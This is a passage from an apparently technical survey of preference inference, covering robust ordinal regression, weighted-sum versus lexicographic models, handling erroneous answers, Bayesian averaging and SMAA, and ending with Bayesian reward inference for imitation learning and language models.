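A worst case like this needn't arise often. George and colleagues measured running times on random problems, with scores from 0 to 5 and statements chosen so that they never formed a circle. They compared a general-purpose commercial solver with two search algorithms of their own. These first add as many single criteria as they can, as the greedy algorithm does, and only then try groups. When scores combine by addition, the search never has to undo the single-criterion steps, which saves a great deal of work. These are the average times:

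| Criteria | Stated preferences | General-purpose solver | Their search algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 0.2 seconds | 0.003 seconds or less |
| 15 | 15 | 220 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| 20 | 10 | 150 seconds | 0.04 seconds or less |
| 20 | 15 | More than 11 hours | 0.3 seconds |

So the theoretical result is no obstacle for an assistant that compares cars on a handful of criteria, but it starts to matter with several dozen criteria. The researchers skipped problems with 40 or more criteria and 25 or more statements because those would have taken too long. They also had no real data, and real answers could be easier or harder than random ones.

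Designers who need guaranteed speed can fix the groups in advance, such as by deciding that purchase price and running costs always count together. Each group then acts as a single criterion, and the greedy algorithm works again. But fixing the groups shrinks the family of models, so it may change what can be inferred from her answers.

### Robust ordinal regression

Robust ordinal regression applies the same idea to additive value functions. *Ordinal regression revisited* (Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński, 2008) keeps every such function that agrees with the person's comparisons between a few reference options.

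The test is still a linear programme even though these functions can be curved. It treats the value at each score that occurs, such as *v*₁(4), *v*₁(6) and *v*₁(10), as a separate unknown, so it doesn't require a formula for the curve. The constraints are that the value never falls as the score rises, that the lowest score on each criterion is worth 0, and that the values of the highest scores add up to 1. The total value of an option is a sum of these unknowns, so each stated preference is again a linear inequality.

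A preference is necessary if it holds for every consistent value function, and possible if it holds for at least one. If no consistent value function ranks *b* strictly above *a*, then *a* is necessarily at least as good as *b*. As the person answers more questions, the set of necessary preferences grows and the set of possible ones shrinks, so the two relations converge, as Greco and his co-authors describe it.

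*Supporting the robust ordinal regression approach to multiple criteria decision aiding* (Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco, 2021) gives the example of an analyst comparing how democratic ten countries are. Each country has scores for its electoral process, the functioning of its government, political participation, political culture and civil liberties. The analyst states three preferences: Malaysia over Mongolia, Singapore over Timor-Leste, and the Philippines over Papua New Guinea.

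Ten countries form 45 pairs. Dominance settles 16 of them and the analyst's own statements settle three. Inference from all the additive value functions adds three more, leaving 23 undecided. The three additions are easy to find without a computer. Taiwan, for example, is better than Papua New Guinea because it dominates the Philippines, which the analyst prefers to Papua New Guinea. With five unknown curves and only three statements, the method can't do much more than link statements together.

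### Explaining a conclusion

Sometimes it can do more. *Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps* describes someone who is choosing between two offices. The first has a 45-minute commute, no gym nearby, 450 square metres of space and a cost of 5,000. The second has a 15-minute commute, a gym, 180 square metres and a cost of 12,500. So the first is larger and cheaper, and the second is better placed. The person hasn't compared them, but has made three statements about other offices:

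- (15 minutes, no gym, 400 m², 12,000) is at least as good as (50 minutes, gym, 200 m², 5,000).
- (50 minutes, no gym, 200 m², 5,000) is at least as good as (50 minutes, gym, 400 m², 12,000).
- (50 minutes, gym, 400 m², 12,000) is at least as good as (15 minutes, no gym, 200 m², 12,000).

Let *t* be the value of a 15-minute commute rather than a 50-minute one, *g* the value of a gym, *s* the value of 400 square metres rather than 200, and *c* the value of paying 5,000 rather than 12,000. The statements become

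*t* + *s* ≥ *g* + *c*

*c* ≥ *g* + *s*

*g* + *s* ≥ *t*

Add the first inequality once and the other two twice each. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

*s* + *c* ≥ *t* + *g*

Space and low cost together are worth at least as much as a short commute and a gym, so the first office is necessarily at least as good as the second.

By Farkas's lemma, a standard result in algebra, a linear inequality that follows from others can be obtained by adding up multiples of them. *Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps* uses this to prove that every necessary preference is a sum of the person's own statements and simple facts of dominance. So even though a necessary preference depends on infinitely many value functions, it can be explained without referring to them.

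A list of multiples won't convince many people, though. The paper therefore proposes explaining a conclusion as a chain of swaps, each of which changes only two criteria. For the offices, one such chain is:

1. The first office is better than (50 minutes, no gym, 400 m², 5,000) by dominance.
2. That is at least as good as (15 minutes, no gym, 400 m², 12,000), because the second and third statements together imply that *c* ≥ *t*.
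3. That is at least as good as (15 minutes, gym, 200 m², 12,000), because the first statement and *c* ≥ *t* imply that *s* ≥ *g*.
4. That dominates the second office.

The person can check each step and object to any that seems wrong, without ever seeing a value function.

Some necessary preferences have no such chain. The same three statements imply that (15 minutes, gym, 400 m², 12,000) is at least as good as (50 minutes, no gym, 200 m², 5,000), but no series of two-criterion swaps leads from one to the other. If three or more criteria have many levels, even the shortest chain can be arbitrarily long, which defeats its purpose. The paper bounds the length only when the statements use two levels of each criterion.

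The office example also shows how little the method assumes about values the person hasn't mentioned. If the second office had a ten-minute commute, the conclusion would no longer follow. None of her statements involves a commute shorter than 15 minutes, so a value function can place any value, however large, on cutting the commute from 15 minutes to 10 and still be consistent with them. A weighted sum would apply the same value per minute to those five minutes as to the rest.

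### Showing why a pair is open

When a pair stays open, there is no chain to show. Decision analysts have tried presenting a single representative value function, but it ranks every pair, which hides the disagreement among consistent models. Arcidiacono and his colleagues instead look for a small set of functions that all rank an option higher when it is necessarily better. The set must also include, for each open pair, at least one function that ranks the first option higher and at least one that ranks the second higher.

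The procedure first finds a function that favours one side in as many open pairs as possible, then another that covers as many of the remaining cases as possible, and so on. For the ten countries, this took four functions, but a further optimisation showed that three were enough. These three functions represent everything the infinite set of consistent functions implies about the 45 pairs.

Malaysia and Singapore are one of the open pairs. One of the three functions ranks Malaysia higher, solely because of political participation, on which Malaysia scores 4.44 and Singapore 2.78. Another ranks Singapore higher because of the functioning of government, on which Singapore scores 7.50 and Malaysia 5.71. The analyst can now see which criteria cause the disagreement and may be able to say which difference matters more.

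That is more useful than an unexplained "no conclusion", at least in theory. Arcidiacono and his colleagues call their example didactic and had not yet tried the method on real decisions. The three functions are no more likely to be right than any other consistent function, but someone who sees only those three may think they are the only serious possibilities.

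## How the assumed family of models changes the conclusions

Preference inference, as Wilson and colleagues define it, depends on a chosen family of models. Two facts with short proofs determine how far anyone can trust the results.

Every inferred preference is true if the person's actual rule is in the assumed family and her stated preferences are accurate. This is because an inferred preference holds in every model in the family that agrees with her stated preferences, and her actual rule is one of those models.

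Second, enlarging the family can remove conclusions but never add them. Every model that fitted her answers before still fits them, so a conclusion that holds in every fitting model of the larger family also holds in every fitting model of the smaller one. A conclusion drawn from the smaller family may not hold in the larger one, because an added model may fit her answers and contradict it.

So a designer who adds models makes it more likely that the family contains the person's rule, and pays for it in conclusions.

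The condition about the family covers the list of criteria as well as the form. Suppose car A is red and car B is brown, and the buyer picked A for its colour. No family of rules based only on safety and savings contains her rule, however flexible the family is. Agreement among the models consistent with her preferences wouldn't reveal the problem. Infinitely many weighted sums put G above H, but they aren't independent evidence for that ranking, because they all assume that a point of safety is worth the same at every level.

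### One answer under four families

The buyer's single answer, that A (6,4) is better than B (4,6), supports different conclusions depending on the family.

The most permissive family considered here contains every transitive rule that never prefers a worse score. E (8,5) is at least as good as A on both criteria, and B is at least as good as F (3,6) on both. Since A is better than B, transitivity makes E better than F.

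We need a third criterion to see what additive value functions contribute. Suppose A and B both score 3 for comfort, and the dealer also offers each with better seats that raise its comfort to 8. Call these versions A+ (6,4,8) and B+ (4,6,8). Under the permissive family, a buyer who prefers A to B may still prefer B+ to A+. For example, she might prefer any car with comfort of at least 5 to any car with less, count safety double among the less comfortable cars, and count savings double among the more comfortable ones. She would then choose A over B and B+ over A+ without ever preferring a worse score.

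With an additive value function, her first answer means that

*v*₁(6) + *v*₂(4) + *v*₃(3) > *v*₁(4) + *v*₂(6) + *v*₃(3)

Replacing *v*₃(3) with *v*₃(8) on both sides changes nothing, so A+ is better than B+.

If we assume she uses a weighted sum, we can also conclude that G (10,5) is better than H (6,6), because every set of weights that fits her answer gives safety more than half of the total weight. If we assume she uses a lexicographic rule, we can also conclude that C (7,2) is better than D (6,9), because her answer fits only an order that puts safety ahead of savings.

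Each of these families contains the next, because unequal enough weights reproduce any lexicographic rule on a finite list of cars. For cars with whole-number scores on safety and savings, dominance leaves 3,025 pairs undecided. The table shows how many of these pairs each family settles, and the last column gives the number of false conclusions if the buyer really uses a safety threshold of 5.

| Family | Conclusion it adds | Pairs settled | False for the threshold buyer |
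|---|---|---|---|
| Any transitive rule that never prefers a worse score | E over F | 75 | 0 |
| Additive value functions | A+ over B+ | 75 | 0 |
| Weighted sums | G over H | 1,705 | 500 |
| Lexicographic rules | C over D | 3,025 | 1,375 |

The threshold buyer prefers H to G and D to C, so both of the bolder conclusions are false even though they are unanimous. When the weighted sums all agree on a pair, they are wrong 29 percent of the time. When the lexicographic rules all agree, they are wrong 45 percent of the time.

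More answers may not help. Suppose the assistant asks about C and D, and she picks D. No lexicographic rule fits both answers, so a system that assumed one would detect a problem. But weighted sums with between 1/2 and 7/8 of the weight on safety still fit. They now settle 1,805 pairs, 510 of them incorrectly. Although both her answers were accurate, the assistant has ten more false beliefs than it had after the first. It needs a question like the one about G and H to discover that her rule is outside the family of weighted sums.

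Assuming the wrong family of models can still lead to true conclusions. The conclusion that the threshold buyer prefers E to F is true because it depends only on transitivity and a dislike of worse scores. It would therefore help if a system recorded, with each conclusion, the largest family of models that supports it.

### What weighted sums take for granted

Enlarging a family doesn't always remove conclusions. In the table, for example, the first two families settle the same 75 pairs when there are only two criteria.

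Marinescu, Razak and Wilson (2013), in *Multi-objective Constraint Optimization with Tradeoffs*, prove a more surprising result. They begin with every ordering, including orderings that leave some pairs unranked, that respects dominance and two further conditions:

- Independence: adding the same scores to two options doesn't change which is better.
- Scale invariance: multiplying all the scores of two options by the same positive number doesn't change it either.

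This family is much larger than the family of weighted sums, but the two give exactly the same conclusions. Someone who accepts the two conditions therefore gets everything that weighted sums imply without having to believe that the person computes a sum. For example, we can derive G over H directly:

1. A (6,4) is better than B (4,6). Halving all the scores gives (3,2) better than (2,3).
2. Adding (4,3) to both gives (7,5) better than (6,6), which is H.
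3. G (10,5) is at least as good as (7,5) on both criteria, so G is better than H.

The threshold buyer rejects the second step. If A and B each gain two points of safety, they become (8,4) and (6,6), and she switches to B because both cars now reach her threshold. So independence is the assumption to question before relying on a conclusion like G over H. A designer could ask her directly whether extra safety matters as much in a car that is already safe as in one that isn't.

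### Weighted sums and lexicographic rules compared

Preference inference can also help with problems that have too many solutions to list for a person, such as planning an oil-drilling programme that trades profit against environmental damage. The system looks for undominated options, meaning those for which it does not infer that the person prefers another available option. A family of models that leads to more inferred preferences usually leaves fewer undominated options.

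Marinescu and colleagues give a small example with five yes-or-no decisions and two objectives. Eight outcomes are undominated, ranging from (3,24) to (14,6). Then the decision maker says that a unit of the second objective is worth more than a unit of the first. If we assume weighted sums, only (3,24) and (8,21) remain. If we assume a lexicographic rule instead, the second objective must come first, and only (3,24) remains.

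The shorter list can omit the best option. Lexicographic inference has removed (8,21), which has a total of 29 against 27 and is the best choice for a decision maker who gives the second objective only slightly more weight.

George, Razak and Wilson (2015), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Optimization with Lexicographic and Weighted Average Preference Models*, compare the two families and dominance more systematically. They prove that whenever weighted sums imply that one option is at least as good as another, lexicographic rules imply it too. This can be proved by contradiction. Suppose some lexicographic rule fitted the person's answers but contradicted the conclusion. Because the answers and the conclusion involve only finitely many options, a weighted sum with steep enough weights would rank those options as the rule does. That weighted sum would also fit the answers and contradict the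 conclusion, so weighted sums could not have implied it.

The test for dropping an option determines whether lexicographic rules can leave more undominated options than weighted sums do. If the system drops an option only when another is strictly better in every consistent model, lexicographic rules never leave more, because they are the smaller family. George and her co-authors also consider a second test, which drops an option if another is at least as good in every consistent model and better in at least one. Under this test, lexicographic rules can leave more options.

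For example, suppose a buyer says that A and B, which have the same comfort, are equally good. If the system assumes weighted sums, the models that fit her statement give safety and savings equal weight. They all rate a car with scores (7,7,3) at least as high as one with (5,5,3), and higher unless all the weight is on comfort, so the system drops the second car. If the system assumes the smaller family of lexicographic rules, no rule that uses safety or savings fits her statement, because whichever of the two came first would break the tie between A and B. The remaining rules use only comfort or nothing at all, so they rate the (7,7,3) and (5,5,3) cars as equal, and the system keeps both.

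*Preference Inference Based on Pareto Models* (George and Wilson, 2016) finds the same effect with a family of models that seems cautious. In the simplest version, a person cares about some of the criteria and prefers one option to another if it is at least as good on all of those and better on at least one. She accepts no trade-offs between them. The system has to infer which criteria she cares about.

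With this family of models, the car buyer's answer leads to very bold conclusions. B has more savings than A, so she couldn't call A better if she cared about savings. The only consistent model is that she cares about safety alone. The system therefore infers that C is better than D, and even that she is indifferent between (6,4) and (6,9). One answer was enough to discard a criterion, although ordinary dominance, which requires agreement on every criterion, is the most cautious comparison available.

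George, Razak and Wilson tested dominance, weighted sums and lexicographic rules on three kinds of problem:

- Vertex covering, with two, three or five objectives. A typical case would be placing cameras at junctions so that every street has one at an end.
- Random networks of choices, also with two, three or five objectives.
- Auctions in which the system picks the winning bids by price, risk of failed payment and quality.

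*The comparison of multi-objective preference inference based on lexicographic and weighted average*, published in 2016, reports experiments on random trade-offs that fitted both a weighted sum and a lexicographic rule, such as "one unit of the first objective plus two of the fourth is at least as good as one unit of the third". Each run had a limit of 20 minutes. Lexicographic rules left fewer undominated solutions than weighted sums or dominance, but took longer to compute. The paper describes the lexicographic inferences as "much stronger".

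The random trade-offs did not come from a real person, so the experiments measure how decisive each family's conclusions are, not how often they are correct. They show that the choice of family has a large practical effect, but give no reason to prefer lexicographic rules for someone whose rule is unknown.

### Pooling several forms

A designer who doesn't know which form a person's preference model takes can include several forms in the assumed family. A conclusion then follows only if every form that fits the person's answers implies it. The system can run the consistency test for each form separately and keep the conclusions shared by all the forms that fit.

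If the car buyer may be using a weighted sum, a lexicographic rule or a threshold rule, we can settle 1,075 of the 3,025 pairs. In each of these, the safer car scores at least 6 for safety and the other at most 4, and the gap in safety is at least as large as the gap in savings. That is 630 fewer pairs than if we assume a weighted sum, but the conclusions hold for a buyer who uses any of the three forms. Allowing all additive value functions would settle only 75 pairs. Considering a few plausible forms can therefore be a reasonable compromise between assuming one form and allowing almost any.

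One well-chosen question, whether the buyer prefers G or H, can recover much of the loss. If she picks H, only threshold rules remain, and they determine her preference in 2,475 pairs. If she picks G, the threshold rules drop out, and the remaining models determine her preference in 1,705. But one careless click on this question could eliminate the correct form from the pool.

The pool may also omit the buyer's actual form. Suppose she adds three points to a car's savings score if its safety is at least 5. This agrees with her answer, since A is worth 7 and B is worth 6. Between (10,0) and (0,10), all three forms favour the first car, but she values it at 3 and the second at 10. Her rule combines a threshold with a trade-off, and no form in the pool does both.

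### Separate verdicts for separate forms

Pooling gives "no conclusion" about a pair of options both when none of the forms can rank them and when different forms rank them in opposite orders. Greco and Słowiński (2024) distinguish these cases in *Representation of preferences for multiple criteria decision aiding in a new seven-valued logic*. They apply the approach to both value functions and outranking models such as ELECTRE.

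Their example is a dean who compares students from three perspectives. The first gives equal weight to mathematics, physics, literature and philosophy. The second gives the two sciences 40 percent each and the two humanities 10 percent each, and the third gives them 30 and 20 percent each. The dean isn't sure of the exact weights, so each may vary by up to 15 percent of its value. Within a perspective, "this student is at least as good as that one" is true if it holds for all the permitted weights, false if it fails for all of them, and unknown otherwise.

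Combining three perspectives gives seven possible verdicts:

| Verdict | Results in the three perspectives |
|---|---|
| True | True in all |
| Sometimes true | True in one or two, unknown in the rest |
| Unknown | Unknown in all |
| Contradictory | True in one or two, false in the rest |
| Fully contradictory | True in one, false in one, unknown in one |
| Sometimes false | False in one or two, unknown in the rest |
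| False | False in all |

The first student has 80 in mathematics, 90 in physics, 50 in literature and 70 in philosophy. The second has 70, 80, 80 and 70 in the same subjects. The first student is always worse if the dean weights the subjects about equally, and always better if the dean strongly emphasizes science. In the intermediate perspective, the ranking depends on the exact weights. Because the ranking reverses between perspectives, the verdict is "fully contradictory".

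The same analysis applies to the car buyer's three possible forms. E over F is true. G over H is contradictory because weighted sums and lexicographic rules imply it, while threshold rules imply the opposite. C over D is fully contradictory because lexicographic rules imply it, threshold rules imply the opposite, and weighted sums leave it open. A contradictory verdict calls for a question about form next, while an unknown one calls for more information about the numbers.

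An outranking model and a weighted sum can each imply preferences that the other leaves open. In a version of ELECTRE where a winning set of criteria needs more than half the weight, the buyer's answer implies that safety alone is enough to win and that being two points behind on savings doesn't trigger the veto. So (7,4) is better than (6,6), which weighted sums leave open. Weighted sums imply that (10,0) is better than (0,10), which ELECTRE leaves open because a ten-point gap might trigger the veto. A designer who accepts only what both models imply would accept neither conclusion.

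### Keeping only the simplest models

Another way to handle a very large family is to use only the simplest models that fit the person's answers. *Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions* (Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues, 2023) does this and makes a prediction if all of those models agree.

Their options are sets of elements, such as the flavours in a frozen yogurt or the genres of a film. A model lists the elements and combinations that matter and gives each one a value, which may be negative. The value of an option is

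*f*(*A*) = the sum of *v*(*S*) over every listed element or combination *S* that *A* contains

Suppose four flavours are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, but combining the first three subtracts 10. A yogurt with only those three is worth 1 + 2 + 3 − 10 = −4, and one with all four is worth 0, the same as a plain yogurt.

A model that can list every combination can represent any ranking of the options. It can therefore fit any consistent set of stated preferences, but it supports few inferences beyond those that come from chaining these preferences together. Gilbert and his co-authors therefore rank models by simplicity. They first minimise the size of the largest combination, then the number of elements and combinations on the list, and then their total size.

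Several models may be equally simple. If someone prefers a mango yogurt to a mint one, she may like mango and not care about mint, or dislike mint and not care about mango. Each explanation needs a single value. The first implies that she would prefer a yogurt with both to a plain one, and the second implies the opposite, so the method makes no prediction about that choice.

The conclusions also depend on how we measure simplicity. Suppose she prefers flavours 1 and 2 to flavours 3 and 4, and also prefers flavours 1 and 2 to flavours 1 and 3. If we rule out values for combinations of flavours, we can explain both preferences with a single value, either a liking for flavour 2 or a dislike of flavour 3. Both explanations imply that flavours 2 and 4 together are better for her than flavour 3 alone. If we still rule out combinations but don't favour explanations with fewer values, she may instead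 like flavour 2 and dislike flavour 4 even more, so that conclusion no longer follows.

If a person's rule isn't simple, it may be outside the set of models that the method keeps, in which case the first fact no longer applies to her. For example, some people in the kidney interviews thought that dependents matter only for young patients. Such a person prefers a young patient with dependents to one without, but considers two old patients equal even if only one has dependents. The simplest explanation of her answer about young patients is that dependents have a positive value, so the method wrongly predicts that she also prefers the old patient with dependents. Only an answer about old patients would force the method to include the interaction between age and dependents.

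New answers can also overturn earlier predictions, which never happens when the family of models is fixed. If she likes mango and mint separately, the method predicts that she will prefer both together to mango alone. If she then says that the two together are worse than plain yogurt, the simple models no longer fit, so the method switches to models that account for the combination and reverses its prediction.

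An experiment with simulated people by Gilbert and colleagues gives some idea of how much the assumed family of models matters. The options were described by eight yes-or-no features, which made 256 options in total. The people's rules used about 12 values on average, usually with combinations of up to four features. The method learned from between 12 and 29 rated options. When it made a prediction about two options with different ratings, it was right more than 85 percent of the time at almost every number of stated preferences. The rival methods were less accurate.

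The remaining errors must come from the preference for simplicity. The simulated people never rated a worse option above a better one, and the full family contained their rules, so inference from the full family would have made no errors on those pairs, though it would have made far fewer predictions.

The researchers also used film ratings from 50 people, with each film described by eight genres:

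| Method | Pairs with a prediction | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest models that fit | 60% | 76% |
| Linear regression | 100% | 55% |
| Support vector machine | 100% | 55% |
| Nearest neighbours | 82% | 48% |

Per 100 pairs, the cautious method made about 46 correct predictions and about 14 incorrect ones, compared with 55 correct and 45 incorrect for regression. But the measure counts any prediction about two equally rated films as incorrect. The study's other figures imply that about 40 percent of the pairs were ties and that regression was right about 90 percent of the time on the rest. So most of regression's errors came from ranking films that the viewer had rated equally, which would do little harm in a film recommender.

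## Answers that contain errors, and weighing models by probability

Preference inference guarantees true conclusions only if the person's answers are accurate, and people don't always give the same answer twice, as the repeated kidney comparisons showed. If each answer has an independent 5 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that 20 answers are all correct is 36 percent.

Suppose the car buyer uses a weighted sum with 0.75 of the weight on safety. She says, correctly, that A (6,4) is better than B (4,6). The assistant asks about E (8,5) and F (3,6), and she clicks F by mistake. Her first answer requires a safety weight above 1/2 and her second a weight below 1/6, so no weight fits both. No consistent model remains, so every conclusion follows trivially, including both "G is better than H" and "H is better than G".

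A wrong answer is harder to notice when it doesn't contradict an earlier one. Suppose the assistant asks about C (7,2) and D (6,9) instead, and she clicks C although she prefers D. Every weight above 7/8 fits both answers, so the assistant has no sign of the error, but it has ruled out her actual weight. It now settles 2,965 of the 3,025 pairs that dominance leaves open, and puts the wrong car ahead in 318 of those it settles.

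### Repairing contradictory answers

The simplest repair is to ask the person again. For lexicographic rules, Wilson and colleagues give a way to find which answers to recheck. They define an inconsistency base, which pairs some of her answers with some of the criteria. Any order of importance that satisfies all her answers must leave out those criteria, so it treats the two options in each of the paired answers as equal. If one of the paired answers says that an option is strictly better, no order can satisfy everything she said, and the designers can start by checking the paired answers with her.

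If they can't ask again, they might drop the fewest answers that restore consistency. Suppose the buyer who clicked F also says, correctly, that G (10,5) is better than H (6,6), which requires a safety weight above 1/5. Of her three answers, only the one about E and F restores consistency when dropped, so this method removes the mistake. In general, it keeps her actual rule only if no other rule in the family contradicts fewer of her answers. It doesn't remove the mistaken click on C, because that click contradicted nothing, and it can discard correct answers if her rule is outside the family.

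A more careful version keeps every model that contradicts at most *k* of her answers. This keeps her own rule if it is in the family and she made no more than *k* mistakes. With *k* = 1, the answers "A over B" and "C over D" leave every weight above 1/2, including her own. But if she has said only "A over B", allowing for one mistake rules out no weights, and the assistant can infer nothing beyond dominance.

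Decision analysts often allow a margin of error instead. Corrente and colleagues ask a person to rank a few options and put blank cards between them, with more cards for a bigger gap. In their example, the cards give four regions values of 18, 15, 9 and 6. No weighted sum of the regions' scores reproduces these proportions, but the closest one matches three regions and misses the fourth by 1.18 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The method then keeps every value function whose total error exceeds the smallest possible error by no more than a set allowance, and derives necessary and possible preferences from them. The allowance applies only to the sizes of the gaps, so every function must still reproduce the person's ranking.

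The designers could extend the idea to contradictory choices by letting a model violate each answer by some number of points. The car buyer's true weight of 0.75 puts E 3.5 points ahead of F, so it violates her mistaken answer by 3.5 points. A weight of 0.2 violates "A over B" by 1.2 points and "F over E" by 0.2, for a total of 1.4, the smallest possible. The closest fit to her three answers is therefore somebody who cares mostly about savings. To keep her true weight, the designers would have to allow 2.1 points above that minimum, which would also admit every weight from 0 to 0.75. A margin makes sense for small misjudgements between nearly equal options, but it handles a wrong click on an easy pair badly, because the easier the pair, the larger the violation.

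The designers can also specify how likely mistakes are and keep every model whose likelihood, the probability it gives to her answers, meets a cut-off. Suppose they use the Bradley-Terry formula and set the cut-off at a seventh of the best model's likelihood. The weight that best fits the three answers is about 0.33. Her true weight has a third of that weight's likelihood, so it is kept. But so is every weight from 0 to about 0.92, and these weights give conflicting rankings of every pair that dominance doesn't settle.

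More answers would narrow the range. With many answers and one unknown weight, this cut-off keeps the true weight in the range about 95 percent of the time, if the formula describes her mistakes correctly. This guarantee is weaker than that of strict inference and depends on an extra assumption, but that assumption can hold for people who sometimes click the wrong button.

### Averaging over forms

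A cut-off treats a model that barely passes the same as the best one and ignores a model that barely fails. Bayesian averaging instead gives each model a probability. The designers start with a prior for each model, which is how probable they consider it before the person answers. They multiply each prior by the model's likelihood and rescale the results to add up to 1.

Take the buyer's single answer, "A over B", and assume for now that she makes no mistakes. The designers consider the three forms equally probable, so each has a prior of 1/3. They also need a prior for the numbers within each form:

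- **Weighted sum.** Every safety weight from 0 to 1 is equally likely. She picks A if the weight is above 1/2, so her answer has a probability of 1/2.
- **Lexicographic rule.** Safety first and savings first are equally likely. She picks A if safety comes first, so the probability is again 1/2.
- **Threshold rule.** Every threshold *t* from 0 to 10 is equally likely. She picks A only if *t* is above 4 and at most 6, so the probability is 1/5.

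Averaged over the three models, her answer had a probability of (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/5)/3 = 2/5. Given that answer, the probability of the weighted sum is (1/3 × 1/2)/(2/5) = 5/12. The probability of the lexicographic rule is also 5/12, and that of the threshold rule is (1/3 × 1/5)/(2/5) = 1/6.

The threshold rule's probability falls from 1/3 to 1/6, even though a threshold of 5 explains her answer perfectly. A form's probability depends on how well its models predicted her answer on average, and most thresholds between 0 and 10 would have made her choose B.

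The weighted sums that fit her answer all rank G above H, and so does the safety-first rule, while the threshold rules that fit rank H above G. The probability that G is better is therefore 5/12 + 5/12 = 5/6. The safety-first rule ranks C above D, the threshold rules rank D above C, and a quarter of the remaining weights rank C above D. The probability that C is better is therefore 5/12 + 5/12 × 1/4 = 25/48, or 52 percent.

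These figures depend heavily on the priors. If the designers think a sensible threshold lies between 3 and 7, half of those thresholds explain her answer, so all three forms stay at 1/3 and the probability that G is better drops to 2/3. The designers might instead decide not to count the lexicographic rule separately, since very unequal weights already reproduce it on a finite list of cars, and give the two remaining forms a prior of 1/2 each.

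| Prior | G better than H | C better than D |
|---|---|---|
| Three forms, threshold from 0 to 10 | 83% | 52% |
| Three forms, threshold from 3 to 7 | 67% | 42% |
| Weighted sum and threshold only, threshold from 0 to 10 | 71% | 18% |

Nothing the buyer said favours one row over another, but an assistant that recommends the more probable car would choose C under the first prior and D under the other two.

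E is better than F with a probability of 1 in every row. If her answers are free of errors, a necessary preference, on which all consistent models agree, has a probability of 1 under any prior that allows for at least some of those models. The probability of any other preference depends on the prior the designers choose.

Averaging copes much better with mistakes. Suppose the buyer clicks the wrong car one time in ten, whatever the pair. Under the first prior, her choice of A over B now gives the threshold rule a probability of 21 percent and G a 77 percent chance of being better than H. If she then picks H over G, the threshold rule rises to 56 percent. Under strict inference, that one click would have eliminated every weighted sum and lexicographic rule. Here they still have a combined probability of 44 percent, which a few more answers could raise again. But a form that the designers never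 considered has a prior of zero, so no answer can raise its probability.

### Counting how often each option wins

Decision analysts have their own version of this, called stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA), which dates from 1998. As Corrente and colleagues describe it, a computer draws a large sample of the value functions that fit the person's answers and ranks the options with each one. It then reports two kinds of frequency:

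- the rank acceptability index, which is how often an option comes first, second and so on;
- the pairwise winning index, which is how often one option beats another.

The sampling usually uses a method called "hit and run". The computer starts from one set of numbers that fits, draws a line through it in a random direction, moves to a random point on that line that still fits, and repeats from there.

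Suppose the car buyer has to choose among C (7,2), D (6,9) and M (8,0), and the assistant samples safety weights evenly between 1/2 and 1. A large sample would give roughly these results:

| Car | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 64% | 11% | 25% |
| M | 36% | 30% | 33% |
| C | 0% | 58% | 42% |

This is more useful than a list of undecided pairs. The buyer learns that C is never her best choice, although preference inference alone can't establish that D is better than C, nor that M is.

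The percentages depend partly on how the assistant samples. It could instead sample how many points of savings a point of safety is worth, evenly from 1 to 10. That seems just as reasonable, but M then comes first 61 percent of the time and D only 39 percent, even though the buyer and her answer are the same. The results differ because evenly spaced weights put much more emphasis on moderate trade-offs than evenly spaced exchange rates do.

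*Robust measurement of innovation performances in Europe* (Corrente, Garcia-Bernabeu and colleagues, 2019) applies SMAA to European countries, using judgements from experts in universities, industry and government. It reports how often each country takes each rank instead of giving a single ranking. Its value function also includes a term for each pair of criteria, proportional to the lower of the two scores, so it can reward a country for being good at both. This allows for more preferences than a weighted sum does, but the percentages still assume one form of value function.

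### Bounds on how well an AI system will do

AI designers can use probabilities over reward functions to spot problems in a system that looks good on average. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this with Atari games in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. They gave a learner 12 recordings of mediocre play and told it which of any two was better, but hid the scores.

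The researchers first trained a neural network to describe each moment of a game with 64 numbers. They assumed the reward was a weighted sum of these numbers and used the Bradley-Terry formula to model the comparisons. They then drew 200,000 sets of weights, with more probable sets appearing more often. For any way of playing, they could compute the total reward under each set and report the average and a lower bound that 95 percent of the totals exceeded.

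In Beam Rider, a shooting game, the best of four partly trained players had an average of 57.6 and a bound of 31.5. A player that did nothing had an average of 102.5, although its actual score was zero. It survived for nearly 100,000 steps, and the learned rewards probably added a little for each one. But its bound was −1,557, which showed how widely its total varied across the sampled rewards.

In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, the bound was less reliable. A player that never released the ball had a bound of 1.0, higher than the 0.5 for the weakest partly trained player, which scored a couple of points. The best player, with an average score of 401, had a bound of −370, probably because it played so differently from the recordings, the best of which scored 32. Brown and colleagues then added one recording of the best player and one of the player that never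 released the ball, both correctly ranked. The best player's bound rose to 289, and the other player's fell to −13.5.

So the bound was most useful for choosing which behaviour to ask about next. Its "95 percent" probability assumes that the person's values take one form, a weighted sum of learned features, and the researchers assigned no probability to this form being wrong.

Later work has extended the approach to language models, mostly with the same restriction. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), Poddar, Wan and colleagues consider users who want different things, such as detailed or concise responses. A single Bradley-Terry model fitted to both groups may rate the two styles equally. Their system infers a probability distribution over hidden user types from a few of a person's answers, then uses it to predict her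 preferences. The types can score responses very differently, but each follows the Bradley-Terry formula. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) similarly treats the reward as uncertain and updates it from a few demonstrations.

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) try to work out what a language model has learned to value in training. They pair responses from a model trained to be less toxic with responses from the original model, and treat the less toxic model's responses as preferred. Like Brown and his co-authors, they infer a distribution over the weights of a linear reward. They add the data in rounds, using the distribution from one round as the prior for the next, and take a narrowing distribution as evidence that the ambiguity is shrinking. They suggest that a widening distribution could indicate conflicting data or a misspecified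 reward.

That warning sign is weaker than it sounds. In their calculation, the best-fitting variance for each weight satisfies

1/(new variance) = 1/(old variance) + a term that is never negative

The extra term comes from the curvature of the Bradley-Terry loss, and this curvature is never negative. If the optimisation runs to completion, each round therefore narrows the distribution or leaves its width unchanged, even when the answers conflict badly. A narrow distribution can still be centred on the wrong value. For example, an assistant learning from a threshold buyer grew more confident in an incorrect weight of 0.26.

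### When every member of an ensemble is wrong

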